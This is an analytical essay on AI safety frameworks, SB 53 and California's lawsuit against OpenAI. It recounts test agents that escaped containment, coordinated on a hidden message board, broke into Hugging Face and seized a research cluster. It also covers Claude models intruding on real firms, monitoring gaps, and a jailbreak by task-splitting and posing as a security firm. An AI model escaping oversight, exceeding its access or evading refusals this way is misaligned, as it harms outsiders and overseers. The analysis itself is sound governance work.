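The document that OpenAI names as its framework under SB 53 does not contain the requirement disputed in the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. Someone making the same allegation about a new model today could argue that the Preparedness Framework still counts, since OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. They could also argue that a false public statement about following the Preparedness Framework would be misleading. Both arguments are harder to make than pointing to a broken rule in the legal framework itself.

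Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Companies have ordinary reasons for keeping two documents. Laws in different places use different definitions, and a company may hesitate to publish ambitious goals if missing one could lead to a fine. But having two documents also means a company can keep its most specific promises in the one that is harder to enforce.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the legal framework. The company presents material changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of its Irish company, and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. It assesses the whole framework at least once a year. It says it "may" ask outside experts for advice, so this document doesn't commit the company to independent review either.

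### California's lawsuit

The Hugging Face attack led to a much larger case. KQED reported that the incident fell outside California's AI law, SB 53. One likely reason is that the law treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

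California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure, closely monitored conditions but failed to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators full details. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

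OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would continue to work with Bonta's office. His claim about other laboratories is some defence against the charge of unusual carelessness, but not against the charge that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

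*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would come to $200,000, but if the court counted one violation for each of a million people who had relied on a misleading promise, the total would be $2.5 billion.

Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could bind OpenAI more tightly than its own framework does, because the company could not change the order without going back to court. However, a company that fears being sued over its promises may respond by promising less.

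## Which dangers do release decisions miss?

An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so no release decision could have prevented it. Release decisions also miss misuse that falls below or outside the thresholds, open-weight models that catch up a few months later, and abilities that users add to a model after release. Nobody has shown directly that holding models back has reduced harm, but doing so probably gives defenders a few months to repair their systems.

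### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's test environments were supposed to keep most of its agents away from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service on 12 May, and the service gradually became a message board. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet through the same service. One OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who later dealt with the problem did not know how significant this activity was.

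On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it stopped working. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the cyber tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and some began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data and internal credentials. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and, on 19 July, gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert the same day led staff to investigate.

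Most of the agents already had the answers. They kept going because the public description of the test said that an answer counted only if the agent had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in did not raise the agents' scores.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the board between 7 and 13 July. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

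Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days later. Its own technical report shows that it missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network.

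### Which rules applied to the test

According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, High rather than Critical in cybersecurity. Its account of the incident gives no level for the research model. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a High model, but a test may not count as "use". Two watchdogs suspected that the models involved were Critical. If the research model was, it also needed safeguards during development.

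A developer tests a model to find out which capability level it has reached, so the model can do harm during the test, before the developer knows which rules apply.

OpenAI had also left out two protections that might have stopped the attack. The first was the set of instructions and controls around its public products. OpenAI later found in a test that ChatGPT's normal set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The second was monitoring of the model's reasoning, which at the time covered many training runs and most internal coding work but not these evaluations. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

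OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easy test, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors. Another model's escape in September was a fairer test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the model had already reached the internet, so monitoring shortened the incident but did not prevent it.

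### Intrusions at other developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. A developer that tests on this scale can therefore harm outsiders even if almost every run goes as planned. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

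| Model | What it reached | What it did when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that shared a name with the fictional target, including several hundred rows of its data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers that ran a harmful software package it had published, and then more systems at a security company | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
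| An internal research model | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, they did have access. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for much of what happened, but Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising in its written reasoning that the company was real. Anthropic also says that how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, and that it will focus more training on this.

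Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, so no level of hacking skill would have triggered extra controls on these tests. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testers. Meta has also disclosed that a model reached real organisations during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

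OpenAI and Anthropic removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, so safety during the tests depended entirely on containment. Developers should therefore have to show that the test environment is secure before they remove the safeguards. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring a safety review at each stage and training its frontier models without live internet access.

Break-ins during tests are only part of the danger before release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that a malicious employee could misuse a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests, or steal its weights. A model could also quietly sabotage the research behind its successors by altering figures or hiding inconvenient results. A release review might miss this, especially if the developer used the same model to prepare the evidence.

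### Misuse below or outside a threshold

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

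The attackers got past the model's refusals by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. The model's mistakes slowed them down. It sometimes falsely reported having working passwords, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections did not cover this kind of attack, because they were meant to counter chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's High threshold may not have covered it either. A company could argue that the model did not automate whole operations, since people still made the main decisions. OpenAI did not treat any model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026, about five months after Anthropic detected the campaign.

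The damage was also far smaller than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A threshold set at that level will miss most espionage, fraud and extortion, even if these are the most common misuses of the model.

Developers answer that other policies deal with such misuse. Anthropic investigated the campaign for ten days, during which it banned accounts and notified victims and the authorities. Handling such misuse separately is sensible, because a framework that tried to prevent every crime would restrict a lot of useful work. But developers say much less in advance about how well their ordinary protections must perform. They could set a target for how quickly they detect such campaigns without creating a new capability threshold.

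### Open-weight models that catch up

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Developers cannot monitor or ban people who download an open-weight model.

If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model with the cyber skills of GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. It could take longer, because Astra's attacks on hardened products were much more difficult than most of the tasks the institute used for its comparison. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities seen in the Hugging Face incident "soon".

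A restriction on a closed model prevents little harm once an equivalent model is freely available, because attackers can use that model instead. The harm it prevents before then is roughly *b* × *h* × *L*, where *b* is the share of misuse it stops, *h* is the expected harm per month without it, and *L* is the number of months until the equivalent model is available. If unrestricted access would cause $2 billion of harm a month and the restriction stops 80 per cent of it (both figures are invented), it prevents $6.4 billion of harm over four months and $11.2 billion over seven.

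Restricting access to a new closed model may also affect how long open-weight developers take to match it. If they train partly on the answers of closed models, the restriction could slow them down. If they make progress independently, keeping the model private for three months gives the public three months less to prepare between seeing it and being able to download an equivalent one.

Developers of closed models can do little about this by themselves. A common threshold would help only if it also applied to companies that publish their weights. Those companies would have to apply it before publication, since they can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

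### Abilities that people add after release

A pre-release test measures what a model can do with the tools, time and instructions the testers gave it. Users may later build a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and divide up work. They may also let the model run for longer. A longer run was enough for GPT-5.5 to complete one more of the UK institute's longest tasks.

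In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the activity, and that sharing discoveries let agents do far more than any one could have done alone. A test of single agents working for a short time would have missed much of this ability.

Suppose an attack requires five separate discoveries, and each agent has a 2 per cent chance of making each one. An agent working alone would make all five about three times in a billion attempts. If 100 agents share what they find, the chance that at least one of them makes a particular discovery is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and the chance that the group makes all five is about 49 per cent. This calculation assumes that agents succeed or fail independently. Real agents tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

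Developers respond by testing again. Under its legal framework, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months.

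These reviews are more likely to catch the developer's own changes than a scaffold that someone else publishes soon after a review. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still restrict it once staff notice the problem. Developers can't restrict a model this way once its weights are public, so open-weight models need a larger safety margin at release.

### Has holding models back reduced harm?

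Developers' misuse reports show that people try to use models for harm and that the companies catch some of them. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and that attackers mostly used its models to speed up familiar methods. Anthropic's espionage report, published a month later, described work that was much more automated. Both reports appeared before Mythos Preview and Astra, so they provide little evidence about the effect of restricting those models.

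The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success. A rise could mean that more people are attacking or that the company has become better at finding them. A banned user may switch to another model and do the harm there. The count also leaves out people whom a safeguard discouraged from trying.

Severe harm is even harder to study because it is so rare. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 2 per cent without safeguards and 1 per cent with them (invented figures). The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 98 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second, so one such year is almost no evidence that the safeguards worked. Even 30 such years in a row would favour the conclusion that they worked by only about 1.4 to 1.

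The best evidence comes from tests in which researchers compare a model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction comes from such a test. It shows that one safeguard can change a model's behaviour in one test, but not how many real attacks the company has prevented. Anthropic likewise says that its release safeguards would have blocked the behaviour behind its three intrusions.

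Researchers could learn more from the period after a restricted model's abilities become freely available. If attacks that require those abilities rise sharply then, the restriction was probably preventing some of them. A rise would not prove this, because attackers also improve in other ways and victims often cannot tell which model, if any, an attacker used.

### What time is worth to defenders

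Even a temporary restriction can have a lasting effect if people use the time to fix weaknesses. GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for flaws in the Linux kernel, and OpenAI counted 588 of those flaws as previously unknown. If the kernel's maintainers had four months before attackers could find the same flaws, they would need to fix about 147 a month, or 84 a month if they had seven.

Users must then install the repairs. If half of the computers still vulnerable were repaired every two months (an invented rate), 25 per cent would remain vulnerable after four months and about 9 per cent after seven. Those three extra months would cut the number of easy targets by almost two thirds. But defenders gain little from a delay unless they get the restricted model early and can use it to look for the flaws.

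A delay of a few months provides less protection in biology. Governments and companies can improve the screening of DNA orders or store protective equipment in that time, but new vaccines and better ventilation take much longer. If a freely available model would create a 3 per cent chance of a biological attack each year, a perfect four-month restriction would remove about a 1 per cent chance of an attack. That could still justify a restriction with major drawbacks, since such an attack might kill thousands of people, but most of the danger would return when an equivalent open-weight model appeared.

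Extra time is also less useful to defenders such as small water companies, which may depend on equipment that the supplier no longer updates. A warning four months early helps them only if somebody also pays to replace that equipment.
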